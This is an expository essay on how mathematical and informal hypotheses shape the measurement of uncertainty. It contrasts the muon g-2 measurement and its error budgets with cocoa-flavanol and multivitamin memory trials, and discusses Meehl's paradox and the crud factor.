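# Theory-driven and empirically driven science: how mathematical and informal hypotheses affect the measurement of uncertainty

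## Mathematical models, informal hypotheses and the meaning of an error bar

An error bar is a range that a scientist attaches to a result to show how far the result may lie from the truth. Scientists in different fields work out these ranges differently, partly because they start from different kinds of hypothesis. In much of physics, the hypothesis is a mathematical model, a theory written as equations from which a physicist can derive a numerical prediction. In much of psychology, medicine and machine learning, it is an informal hypothesis, a claim in words that does not specify which quantity to measure or what value it should take. Methodologists disagree about whether this difference explains why scientists in some fields find it hard to say how wrong their results might be.

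### Two tests

The muon is a short-lived particle, like an electron but about 207 times heavier, that behaves as a tiny spinning magnet. A number called g relates the strength of the magnet to the spin. The Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces, gives the muon a g slightly above 2, and physicists work with the excess, a = (g − 2)/2. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, describe how they measured it at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago. They sent muons round a ring in a magnetic field B. There the direction of a muon's spin turns faster than the muon itself goes round, and the difference between the two rates has the size

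ω = a × (q/m) × B

where q and m are the muon's charge and mass. The team read ω from an oscillation in the rate at which positrons from decaying muons reached the detectors. They obtained B from the frequency at which protons in water turn in the same field.

In units of 10⁻¹¹, the average of this and earlier experiments is 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) reports the value that the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, a collaboration of theorists, calculated from the Standard Model, which is 116,592,033 ± 62. The two values differ by 38 ± 63, so they agree. The calculated value is a point prediction, meaning a prediction of one value or a narrow range. The equations determined what to measure and, once the theorists had done the calculation, what number to expect.

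COSMOS-Web, an American randomised trial of 3,562 people with an average age of 71, tested claims of a different kind. Participants took a daily cocoa extract or a placebo, and a daily multivitamin or a placebo. *Dietary flavanols restore hippocampal-dependent memory in older adults with lower diet quality* (Brickman, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) examined whether flavanols, compounds in the cocoa extract, improve memory that relies on the hippocampus, a part of the brain sensitive to ageing. This is a directional hypothesis, a claim that one quantity is larger than another, or that two rise together, without specifying by how much.

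To test the hypothesis, the investigators had to decide everything it did not specify. They showed participants 20 words on a screen for three seconds each, then asked them to type as many as they could remember straight away. The main outcome was the number of words recalled when participants were tested after one year. The investigators had first chosen a different test, equally compatible with the hypothesis, which records in milliseconds how quickly a person correctly rejects an unfamiliar shape. They replaced it before data collection ended, without having analysed the data, because older people in a previous trial had scored close to chance on it.

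After a year, the flavanol group recalled 0.08 words more than the placebo group, with a standard error of 0.10 (the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in such an estimate). By contrast, *Multivitamin Supplementation Improves Memory in Older Adults* (Yeung, Alschuler and colleagues, 2023) found a statistically significant gain on the same word count with a multivitamin. In *Multivitamin improves memory in older adults, study finds* (2023), the US National Institutes of Health told readers that memory had improved, but a commentary on the medical site MDedge pointed out that recall after a delay had not. The review *Addressing nutritional gaps with multivitamin and mineral supplements* cites a meta-analysis of ten trials that also found better immediate recall but no significant change in delayed recall. Whether multivitamins appear to improve memory therefore depends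 on when the experimenter asks for the words. Whether either count captures what people mean by memory is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent.

### When a prediction fails

Both tests depended on auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about instruments, conditions or measures that a test needs besides the theory under test. Spescha (2026), in *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, counts background theories, apparatus and data analysis among them. A failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set is false, not which part. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem, who argued for it in 1906, and W. V. Quine, who did so in 1951.

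The muon provides a recent example. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) gives the theorists' 2020 value as 116,591,810 ± 43 in the same units. This is about 262 below the present measured average, nearly six times the combined uncertainty of the two numbers. A gap of that size could have meant that the Standard Model lacks a particle. But the calculation also needs an estimate of how particles that interact through the strong force, which appear and vanish around the muon, alter its magnetism. In 2020 the theorists took this estimate from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. Results from a later collision experiment, CMD-3, differed so much from the older ones that Aliberti and colleagues saw no meaningful way to combine them. They instead used lattice QCD, which computes the effect directly from the theory of the strong force on a grid of points in space and time.

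The predicted value rose by 223 and the conflict with experiment disappeared. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) attributes the shift almost entirely to this one replacement. Physicists cannot yet explain why the collision experiments disagree with one another, so the Standard Model's agreement with experiment is provisional. The episode is also a reason not to trust a prediction simply because it comes from equations. If the newer prediction is right, the 2020 prediction was wrong by about five times its stated uncertainty.

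The investigators in the flavanol trial faced a similar choice. Their main comparison showed no detectable benefit. Flavanols may do nothing for memory, typed word lists may be a poor measure of hippocampal function, or most participants may already have been eating enough flavanols. Brickman and colleagues favoured the last explanation. In a planned comparison among the third of participants with the poorest diets, the flavanol group recalled 0.28 more words than the placebo group, averaged over three years. But in an unplanned analysis of participants whose urine indicated the highest flavanol intake, those who took the supplement recalled 0.54 fewer words than those on placebo. If the benefit simply levelled off once people ate enough flavanols, there should have been no difference between these two groups. Brickman and colleagues suggested that the groups had been unequal at the start,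 which places the blame on another auxiliary hypothesis, that randomisation had made them comparable.

The two cases differ in how far anyone could check the excuse. The theorists could calculate how much the suspect input contributed to the muon's value and see whether replacing it closed the gap. No equation relates a shortage of flavanols to a number of forgotten words, so nobody could say whether the participants' diets were good enough to explain the missing benefit.

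### Form and order

Accounts of theory-driven and empirically driven science often conflate two distinctions. The first is whether a hypothesis is expressed in equations or in words. The second is whether researchers state a hypothesis and then collect data to test it, or collect data and then look for a hypothesis that fits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* traces the second distinction back to Aristotle, who distinguished between reasoning that moves from observations towards general principles and reasoning that moves in the opposite direction. "Theory-driven" and "empirically driven" refer only to the second distinction. All four combinations of form and order occur, and none is confined to a single field.

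As a test of the Standard Model, the Fermilab measurement started from a mathematical hypothesis. Psychologists also run tests of this kind. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for how animals learn to associate a signal with a reward. On each trial, the strength of the association changes in proportion to the difference between the reward the animal receives and the reward predicted by all the signals present together. The equation implies that two signals, each fully trained on its own, should both lose strength if they are then presented together with only the usual reward. Experimenters have tested for this loss and found it.

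Mathematical hypotheses can also come after the data. Paul Dirac's theory predicted that g for the electron is exactly 2, but in the late 1940s Polykarp Kusch and Henry Foley measured a different value. Their result prompted Julian Schwinger to derive a corrected formula, g = 2 + α/π, where α sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Isaac Newton, too, based his argument for universal gravitation on observed phenomena and declined to derive it from first principles.

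The main flavanol comparison began with a hypothesis in words, which the investigators had registered along with their chosen outcome. Part of that hypothesis came from an earlier three-month trial, in which the same research group noticed that flavanols improved memory most consistently in people with the poorest diets. This led them to propose that a lack of flavanols contributes to memory loss in old age. Physicists have also made discoveries from observations that they first explained in words. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen saw a fluorescent screen glow near a covered discharge tube and concluded that he had found a new kind of ray, which no equation had led him to expect.

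Data that suggested a hypothesis cannot also independently test it, whether the hypothesis is an equation or a sentence. A larger trial with new participants was the right response to the earlier flavanol result, and it would also have been right if the hypothesis had been mathematical.

### Intervals and coverage

A directional hypothesis doesn't specify the size of a difference, so researchers can't use it to calculate a distribution of expected results. They can calculate one for a difference of exactly zero, as Meehl (1967) explains in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*. They therefore test a null hypothesis, which in psychology is usually that there is no effect, and try to reject it. If flavanols had no effect, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.08 words, in either direction, in about 42 of every 100 such trials, so the result gives no reason to reject the null hypothesis.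 For the multivitamin, the figure was 2.5 in 100, below the customary threshold of 5. Rejecting the null hypothesis there supports only a statement about average word counts. Meehl warned against assuming equal support for the theory behind such a statement, since the theory usually contains much more.

A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict on the null hypothesis. Researchers calculate this range from the data using a method whose intervals would contain the true value a stated percentage of the time if the study were repeated many times. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. For the flavanol comparison, it runs from about −0.12 to 0.28 words. The trial failed to find a benefit, and the interval also makes an average benefit of much more than a quarter of a word implausible.

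Coverage is how often intervals made by a given procedure contain the true value. If θ is the true value, and L and U are the ends of the interval, which vary from sample to sample, coverage is the probability that L ≤ θ ≤ U. This probability describes the procedure, because any single interval either contains θ or does not. Physicists commonly draw error bars that extend one standard error on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which gives coverage of about 68% when errors follow a normal distribution.

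Whether an interval has its stated coverage depends on two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from having a finite number of observations, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Systematic uncertainty concerns a bias that all the observations share, which more of the same data do not remove. In the Fermilab runs from 2021 to 2023, for example, the statistical uncertainty was 13.3 and the systematic uncertainty was 8.9, in units of 10⁻¹¹. Adding the earlier runs reduced the statistical uncertainty to 11.4 but did not reduce the systematic uncertainty, which was 9.1, because the team assumed that a remaining error in the magnetic field calibration, for example, would affect every run alike.

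If a researcher ignores a bias shared by all the observations, collecting more data makes the confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value, because they narrow around the wrong one. Suppose the bias equals one standard error. Nominal 95% intervals then contain the true value about 83% of the time. Collecting four times as many observations halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, so coverage falls to about 48%. With sixteen times as many, it falls to 2%.

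Bounding the uncertainty of a result means giving an interval and justifying a statement of how often such intervals contain the true value. This requires a defined quantity to measure, and an account of the biases that could shift the interval, with a limit on the size of each. The muon's anomalous magnetic moment is a defined quantity, and so is the average difference in immediate word recall between people who take flavanols for a year and people who take a placebo. "Memory", in the claim "flavanols improve memory", is not, so the 95% confidence level for the difference in word recall does not apply to that claim.

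### Three claims about informal hypotheses

The contrast lends some support to the claim that informal hypotheses prevent a full account of uncertainty. Going from "memory" to a count of typed words requires decisions that could have been made differently, and the interval from −0.12 to 0.28 does not reflect them. But investigators can define a quantity by decision and register it, as the COSMOS-Web team did, and theorists with a complete set of equations can still publish an uncertainty that is too small. Spescha explains the greater precision of the natural sciences differently. He argues that particle physicists rely on far more auxiliary hypotheses than social scientists do, but can isolate, test and adjust the parts of an apparatus, while social scientists must choose between ways of handling data that seem equally sound. If he is right, control over the experiment may matter more than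 whether the hypothesis is mathematical or informal.

The bolder conclusion that rigour cannot be defined follows only if rigour consists in bounding uncertainty, which many would dispute. Someone could instead define rigour as careful measurement or open reporting and still accept everything said about informal hypotheses. Philosophers also disagree about scientific method more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some still hold that one method is essential to science, while others think the success of any methodological rule depends so heavily on context that the rule explains nothing by itself.

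The remaining claim is that scientists can rule out wrong methods even if they never agree on a right one. If a researcher's 95% intervals contain the true value only 48% of the time, the researcher has made a mistake by their own stated standard. Informal hypotheses make such mistakes harder to expose, because checking coverage requires a true value, and a claim like "improves memory" does not have one until somebody chooses a measure.

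## How physics builds an error budget

An error budget lists every recognised source of uncertainty in a result and gives the size of each. Particle physicists build one in a fairly fixed order. They derive a prediction from existing theory, model the apparatus, use separate data to limit their uncertainty about it, and combine all of this in a single function from which they calculate an interval.

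### From prediction to interval

Forde and Paganini want machine learning researchers to copy the procedure. Their paper, *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019), describes how it works in a search for new particles. Physicists calculate what the detectors should record if the Standard Model is complete (the null hypothesis) and what they should record if a proposed new theory is true. Both calculations include the known uncertainties, so physicists can estimate, before taking any data, how small an effect the experiment could detect.

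Physicists need a model of the apparatus to compare a theory's predictions about particles with the electrical signals a detector records. In the Fermilab muon experiment, a curve with five adjustable numbers describes the ideal signal, a count of positrons that oscillates as it dies away. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, explain that when physicists subtracted this curve from the data, other oscillations remained, caused by the muon beam swaying and changing width inside the ring. Ignoring the strongest of these would have shifted the measured frequency by about 800 parts per billion (ppb), more than six times the uncertainty of the final result. The team added terms for the beam's motion until only noise remained, which brought the curve to about 40 adjustable numbers.

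Most of those numbers are nuisance parameters, quantities of no interest in themselves whose values affect the result. Physicists often limit a nuisance parameter with separate data. The Fermilab team, for example, flashed lasers at its detectors to track changes in their sensitivity. The main data and the separate data come together in the likelihood:

L(m, v) = P(x; m, v) × P(z; v)

Here m is the quantity physicists want to measure, and v is one or more nuisance parameters. The main data are x, and the separate data, z, depend on v but not on m. P(x; m, v) is the probability of obtaining x for particular values of m and v, and P(z; v) is the probability of obtaining z for the same v. The two probabilities are multiplied because the two sets of data are independent. L therefore measures how well each choice of m and v accounts for all the data, not the probability that those values are true.

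Suppose an instrument gives a reading of 100, with a statistical uncertainty of 3. It may read too high by an unknown amount v. A calibration finds no offset, but has an uncertainty of 4. If both errors follow normal distributions, the likelihood is greatest where this sum is smallest:

(100 − m − v)²/3² + v²/4²

For each possible m, physicists choose the v that makes the sum smallest. The sum then simplifies to (100 − m)²/(3² + 4²), or (100 − m)²/5². The 68% interval contains every m for which this sum is at most 1, so it runs from 95 to 105, and the result is 100 ± 5. An instrument with a single error of 5 would give the same result, which is why physicists combine independent uncertainties by adding their squares. A less accurate calibration would widen the interval, because more values of m would fit the data well with some choice of v.

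### What more data can achieve

Suppose a theory predicts 112 ± 2 for the same quantity. The gap between prediction and measurement is 12, and its uncertainty is √(5² + 2²), or about 5.4. The gap is therefore 2.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 2.6% of the time.

Four times as much data would halve the statistical uncertainty to 1.5, but the total would fall only to √(1.5² + 4²), or 4.3. If the reading stayed at 100, the gap would grow to 2.5 standard deviations. Even unlimited data could not raise it above 2.7, because the calibration would still be uncertain by 4. A physicist who left the calibration uncertainty out of the budget would calculate a gap of 3.3 standard deviations with the original data and 4.8 with four times as much.

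Reducing systematic error takes different work from reducing statistical error. The Fermilab team halved both between its first and second results. *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024) attributes the improvement to more than four times as much data, as well as better running conditions, improved analysis and measurements dedicated to particular sources of error.

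### Three classes of systematic uncertainty

Systematic uncertainties differ in how physicists arrive at their sizes. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, uses a classification that the particle physicist Pekka Sinervo proposed in 2003, with three overlapping classes:

- **Class 1** uncertainties come from separate data. Many calibration uncertainties belong here, including the one in the example above, and physicists can reduce them by taking more calibration data.
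- **Class 2** covers almost everything else that might bias the measurement, such as a correction that physicists estimate by simulation.
- **Class 3** uncertainties lie in the theory needed to interpret a measurement. Physicists can work out the radius of the proton from the energy levels of hydrogen in which a muon replaces the electron, but they must apply more than 20 theoretical corrections. Any of these could be wrong even if the measurement were perfect.

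Class 2 often requires judgement. In the muon experiment, a pulsed magnet called a kicker pushes each bunch of muons onto its orbit and leaves behind electric currents that disturb the magnetic field for tens of microseconds. The team measured the disturbance at a few positions and needed a model for the rest of the beam. One model had currents only in the kicker's metal plates, and another also had them in the surrounding vacuum chamber. The team expected currents in both places, but only the first model matched the measurements, and they found no explanation. Aguillard and colleagues calculated the correction from that model and took the difference between the two models as its uncertainty, about 15 ppb.

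This is a sensible convention, but no data show that the true error follows a normal distribution of that width. Calibration data supply the factor P(z; v) in the likelihood for a Class 1 uncertainty, but physicists have to choose it for a case like the kicker. Forde and Paganini accept that such judgement calls are unavoidable.

### Blind analysis

When a budget depends on judgement, physicists may stop looking for mistakes once their answer looks right. Blind analysis guards against this by hiding the answer until the analysis is complete. At Fermilab, physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the detector signals and kept its exact frequency secret. Each analysis group also added its own unknown offset.

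Shortly before the end, the groups switched to a common offset so they could compare their answers without learning the true one. Aguillard and colleagues report that the comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven main analyses, which changed the results by a few ppb. The outside physicists revealed the clock frequency only after the team had frozen every part of the calculation.

Blinding does not help with mistakes unrelated to the expected answer. While preparing the final result, the team found three faults in its earlier analyses, which had also been blind. It had underestimated the effects of a small drift in detector sensitivity and of the kicker currents, and had made a sign error in one correction. The three fixes happened to shift the result from the second and third runs in the same direction, by a total of 98 ppb. This is more than the 78 ppb the team now gives as that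 result's entire systematic uncertainty.

### Five sigma

By convention, particle physicists announce a discovery only when a result differs by at least five standard deviations (5σ) from what they would expect without new physics. If errors follow a normal distribution, chance produces an excess that large about once in 3.5 million attempts. Bailey calls the rule ad hoc and traces it to experience with results that later experiments failed to confirm. The 5σ threshold is better understood as a safety margin than as a literal probability, because surveys find that repeated measurements disagree badly far more often than a normal distribution implies.

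The margin also allows for searches in many places. A team looking for a particle of unknown mass examines many possible masses, and each one gives chance another opportunity to produce an excess. If the probability of a false excess in one place is p, the probability of at least one among N independent places is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For an excess of 3σ, p is about 0.00135. With 100 places to look, the probability of finding at least one such excess by chance is about 13%. An excess of 5σ found among 100 places is about as surprising as one of 4σ in a single place chosen beforehand.

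Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. Neighbouring masses are not independent, so N is not the number of masses examined. In 2010 Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells published a method for estimating the correction in such cases. The muon measurement did not need this correction, because the Standard Model predicts a single value for a single quantity.

### The budgets behind the muon result

The final Fermilab value for the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, from all six runs, is 116,592,070.5 ± 14.8 in units of 10⁻¹¹, an uncertainty of 127 ppb. Aguillard and colleagues give this budget for the last three runs, which supplied most of the data:

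| Source | Correction (ppb) | Uncertainty (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number of positrons | – | 114 |
| Fitting the oscillation | – | 30 |
| Electric fields that focus the beam | +347 | 27 |
| Vertical motion of the muons | +175 | 9 |
| Detector response as the beam moves | −33 | 15 |
| Muon lifetimes that depend on momentum | +26 | 27 |
| Muons lost from the ring | 0 | 2 |
| Mapping and tracking the magnetic field | – | 34 |
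| Calibrating the magnetic probes | – | 34 |
| Currents left by the kicker | +37 | 22 |
| Vibration of the focusing plates | +21 | 20 |
| Constants measured elsewhere | – | 22 |
| Total | +572 | 139 |

The corrections add up to about four times the final uncertainty, so the result depends heavily on how well the team understood its equipment. The physicists did not know about all of these effects when they began, and discovered only during the experiment that the focusing plates vibrated. In the first run, 2 of 32 resistors were faulty and the beam drifted. While investigating, the team learned that a muon's spin direction is related to where in the beam the muon decays, which can bias the measured frequency whenever the beam moves.

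Further checks could also increase the uncertainty. When the team compared its magnetic probes with a type that uses helium, the two disagreed by 1.7 standard deviations. Early comparisons with probes from a Japanese experiment were also inconsistent, although later ones agreed well. The team added 25 ppb to the budget to allow for this, which made its stated uncertainty for the magnetic field larger than in the previous publication.

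Theorists keep a budget for the prediction as well. Aliberti and colleagues list these contributions, in units of 10⁻¹¹:

| Contribution | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic force | 116,584,718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Strong force: light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Strong force: vacuum polarisation | 7,045 | 61 |
| Total | 116,592,033 | 62 |

Theorists used to estimate the effect of vacuum polarisation from collision experiments, and now calculate it using lattice QCD. This effect accounts for 0.006% of the predicted value but nearly all of the prediction's uncertainty.

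*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) reported a first Fermilab result 3.3σ above the prediction of the time. The difference is now 0.6σ because the method of calculating the prediction has changed. Under the old method it would be 5.8σ, which is beyond the threshold for a discovery.

In the 2020 budget, theorists had added extra uncertainty to cover a disagreement between two collision experiments, BaBar and KLOE. CMD-3 then produced a result more than 5σ from KLOE's. A panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team in a series of seminars and found no mistake. Aliberti and colleagues also saw no scientific grounds for discarding any of the other data.

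One possible explanation is that some of the older budgets are missing an entry. To interpret their data, the collision experiments simulate the extra photons that particles emit. These simulations had treated pions, the most important particles the collisions produce, as points without internal structure. According to Hertzog and Hoferichter, such a simulation could not reproduce the directions in which pions emerged at CMD-3, but a calculation that included the pions' structure could. The effect cancels out of CMD-3's own total, but related effects might not cancel in BaBar or KLOE, which used a different technique. Theorists are still working out those effects.

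Calculations published in 2026 support the newer prediction. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, determined the vacuum polarisation to 0.45%, about twice as precisely as the 2025 average, and found no conflict with the measured moment. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2026) describes a version of this group's analysis that takes a small contribution from low-energy collision data, so their evidence is not entirely independent of the disputed experiments.

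*Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (Beltran, Conigli and colleagues, 2026) calculates a smaller, related correction. The result differs by 4.6σ from the value derived from collision experiments without CMD-3. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) reports that the new calculations appear to settle the muon puzzle but clash with other experiments. The conflict between KLOE and CMD-3 is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation, so at least one published error budget probably omits a substantial source of error.

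### Sources nobody listed

A likelihood can include a nuisance parameter only if somebody has thought of it. Physicists look for missing parameters by changing an experiment's conditions and checking whether the result changes. Bailey points out that nobody can change all the apparatus, methods, theory and people at once, so these checks can never rule out a hidden bias.

Physicists at the LEP collider near Geneva, for example, measured the mass of the Z boson, a particle that carries the weak force. They needed to know the energy of the colliding beams, which depends on the magnetic field that steers them. For the first five years, nobody realised that local trains affected the measurement. Improved monitoring then revealed unexpected variations in the field. After a long investigation, physicists traced these to current that leaked from electric railway lines into the ground and flowed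 along the collider's vacuum pipe. A conflict with prediction could not have alerted them, because physicists put the measured mass of the Z boson into the Standard Model, which does not predict it independently.

A prediction did alert physicists when neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos sent about 730 km through the Earth, from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty 7.4, making it a 6σ effect. The team had used a blind analysis. In November it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses, to remove doubts about when the neutrinos had set out, and got nearly the same result.

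Both measurements relied on the same timing equipment. Most physicists suspected an error because the result contradicted relativity, which had passed many precise tests. In early 2012 the OPERA team found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, ten times the stated systematic uncertainty. A smaller fault in a clock had shifted the result in the opposite direction. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, found that the neutrinos did not arrive early. After the OPERA team corrected both faults, its result agreed with the speed of light.

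### Precision and the search for a false assumption

The conflict with relativity left the OPERA team with the Duhem-Quine problem of working out which assumption was false. Duhem thought that no clear method could identify it. Spescha agrees that logic cannot, but argues that experimenters often can, by testing their assumptions piece by piece. They check parts of the apparatus as they add them, and check again after a surprising result. A very large experiment contains many smaller ones, so even with millions of assumptions, physicists may find the false one if they can test enough of them separately. They cannot keep testing forever, so they stop when further doubt seems unreasonable.

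Precise numbers make the search easier, because any explanation has to account for a discrepancy of a particular size. Spescha follows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn in holding that scientists find a numerical discrepancy much harder to explain away than a qualitative one. In the muon budgets, today's uncertainties are less than 1 unit for the electromagnetic and weak contributions, about 10 for light-by-light scattering and 14.5 for the experiment. All are far too small to explain the gap of 262 left by the 2020 prediction. Unless one of these uncertainties was badly wrong, the discrepancy had to come from the vacuum polarisation or from new physics.

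Kuhn also thought that precise anomalies could overturn a theory. The muon discrepancy persisted for about twenty years and grew as measurements improved, yet better calculations removed it. Spescha allows for cases like this, since he accepts that results at the frontier of physics can vary widely before physicists resolve the disagreements.

His argument also depends on the budgets being roughly right, because the size assigned to each source of error is an auxiliary hypothesis. Anyone who had trusted OPERA's budget would have ruled out a timing error of 73 nanoseconds and concluded that relativity was false.

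## Why better data make a directional hypothesis easier to confirm

When a theory predicts a number, as the Standard Model does for the muon, greater precision makes the theory's test harder to pass. In 1967 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that in psychology greater precision usually makes the test easier to pass. He called this a paradox because physicists and psychologists improve their experiments in much the same ways and judge them with the same statistics.

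### Meehl's argument

When a theory predicts a value, better instruments or more observations narrow the range of results consistent with the theory. If the theory has nothing to do with reality, a very precise measurement will almost certainly fall outside that range.

A psychologist with a directional hypothesis tries to reject zero, a value that does not come from the theory, and counts a significant difference in the predicted direction as a success. Better data make any real difference easier to detect, so they make zero easier to reject.

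This matters more if the true difference is almost never zero, as Meehl thought. He gave the example of two seemingly unrelated variables, how fast schoolchildren name colours and which religion their fathers prefer. Religion varies with social class, and class varies with vocabulary and with how much a child wants to do well at school tasks. Children of two denominations would have exactly the same average speed only if all such influences were equal or cancelled out.

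If some difference always exists, a powerful enough study will find it, and only its direction remains in doubt. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Meehl imagined one urn containing every possible theory in an area of psychology and another containing every possible two-group experiment. Someone draws a theory and an experiment at random, calls one group "experimental", and declares that the theory predicts a higher score for that group. The prediction is right half the time. As the experiments gain power, the proportion of theories that produce a significant result in the predicted direction therefore approaches one half, although no theory has any connection with its experiment. Meehl thought real theories would do somewhat better, since even his grandmother's ideas about psychology had some truth.

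Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, compared confirmed directional hypotheses with weather forecasts. Nobody would be impressed by a theory of climate that correctly predicted some rain in April, or more rain in April than in May. A theory that correctly named the seven days on which it would rain would attract interest, and one that also gave the number of inches for each day would deserve to be taken seriously.

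The contrast depends on the kind of prediction, so it can arise within a single field. In *Theory Confirmation in Psychology*, Swoyer and Monson (1975) imagined two psychologists with theories about how prune juice affects the hormones of pregnant women. One predicts that women who drink a lot of it will have a higher proportion of boys. The other predicts that the proportion will be 25 percentage points higher. Both find a difference of 25 points. In a small study, the 95% interval runs from −50 to 100, and with 10,000 times as many women, it runs from 24.25 to 25.75. In the larger study, a difference of a fraction of a point would have supported the first prediction, but only a result very close to 25 would have supported the second.

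### The argument in numbers

Let δ be the true difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations of the scores within a group. Suppose that across a field of research δ follows a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation τ = 0.2, and that a worthless theory makes predictions unrelated to δ. With n people in each group, the measured difference d has a standard error of

s = √(2/n)

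Across the field, d varies with standard deviation √(τ² + s²), because both real differences and sampling error contribute to it. At the two-sided 5% level, a study confirms a directional prediction if d is greater than 1.96s. A prediction that δ is 0.3 survives if d is within 1.96s of 0.3. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the worthless theory has these chances of success:

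P(direction confirmed) = 1 − Φ(1.96s / √(τ² + s²))

P(0.3 survives) = Φ((0.3 + 1.96s) / √(τ² + s²)) − Φ((0.3 − 1.96s) / √(τ² + s²))

| People per group | Standard error | Direction confirmed | Prediction of 0.3 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.200 | 8% | 62% |
| 500 | 0.063 | 28% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.020 | 42% | 5% |
| 50,000 | 0.006 | 48% | 2% |

The worthless theory does better with more data if it predicts a direction, and worse if it predicts a number. But these chances do not by themselves tell a researcher how much a success is worth. For that, Swoyer and Monson recommended Bayes' theorem, which compares how probable a result is under different theories. A success multiplies the odds in favour of a true theory over a worthless one by

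P(success if the theory is true) / P(success if the theory is worthless)

A true point prediction survives 95% of the time at every sample size. Its survival multiplies the odds that the theory is true by about 1.5 with 50 people per group, 5 with 500, 18 with 5,000 and 59 with 50,000. For a directional prediction, suppose a true theory always gets the direction right. With 50 people per group, it produces a significant result in about 16% of studies, against 8% for the worthless theory, so a success multiplies the odds by about 1.9. As the samples grow, this figure rises to a limit of 2.

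On this calculation, Meehl was right that more data make success easier, but wrong to conclude that each success then provides weaker support. A success provides weak support at every sample size, because extra data help true and worthless theories about equally. Using smaller studies therefore would not solve the problem. Swoyer and Monson, who had heard colleagues seriously propose avoiding statistical power, called the idea a drastic measure.

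Larger studies also make directional predictions easier to refute. A worthless theory is as likely to produce a significant result in the wrong direction as in the right one, so its risk of a clear failure also rises from 8% to 48%. Researchers would learn a lot from such failures if they took them seriously. Meehl complained that reviewers often counted successes and failures equally, and that investigators used ad hoc explanations to excuse the failures. A theory with more successes than failures then seemed well supported, although a worthless theory gets many of its successes by chance.

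### The crud factor

Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of everything to correlate with everything else. His main evidence in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990) came from a 1966 survey of 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. He and his colleague David Lykken tested all 990 pairs of 45 variables, including birth order, religion, career plans and hobbies, and found a statistically significant relationship in 92% of the pairs. For example, 83% of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. Meehl also cited data from about 25,000 men and 25,000 women who took the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, at the Mayo Clinic. The sexes differed significantly on 507 of its 550 items, including "I like poetry" and "I sometimes tease animals".

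These findings support Meehl's claim that the null hypothesis is almost always false in this kind of research, but they give little information about the size of the relationships, because with 57,000 people a correlation of only 0.01 (on a scale from −1 to 1) is statistically significant. The size of the relationships determines how large a study must be before worthless theories start to pass often.

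Meehl admitted that nobody had an accurate figure for the average correlation. He noted that the MMPI's clinical scales typically correlated with one another at 0.35 to 0.40, but such figures partly reflect the way people answer questionnaires. To illustrate, he assumed an average correlation of 0.30 and two groups of 37 people, which he thought typical of published studies. A theory paired at random with two variables would then succeed about one time in three, compared with the one in twenty that the 5% threshold might suggest. If the average correlation is 0.10, the same calculation gives about one in twelve.

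Later estimates are closer to 0.10. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor*, used two large samples to estimate how large trivial effects could be in aggression research, and other psychologists have since cited 0.10 as a possible value for some fields. The online anthology *Everything Is Correlated* also uses 0.1 as a rough figure, and shows by simulation that chance alone would not produce it. Among 1,000 unrelated variables measured in 1,000 people, only 0.2% of correlations were stronger than 0.1. When two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, so the value of τ in the worked example is plausible.

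All these estimates depend on what counts as crud, which psychologists have not settled. Orben and Lakens's 2020 review, *Crud (Re)Defined*, defines it in a passage quoted in *The regression trap* as the idea that causal structures connect all the variables in correlational research, producing real correlations between them. The review describes a widespread lack of understanding of the term and questions whether anyone can prove that the crud factor exists or estimate it. It also finds that researchers often mention crud to dismiss small but significant effects, which makes the term a convenient way to reject unwelcome results.

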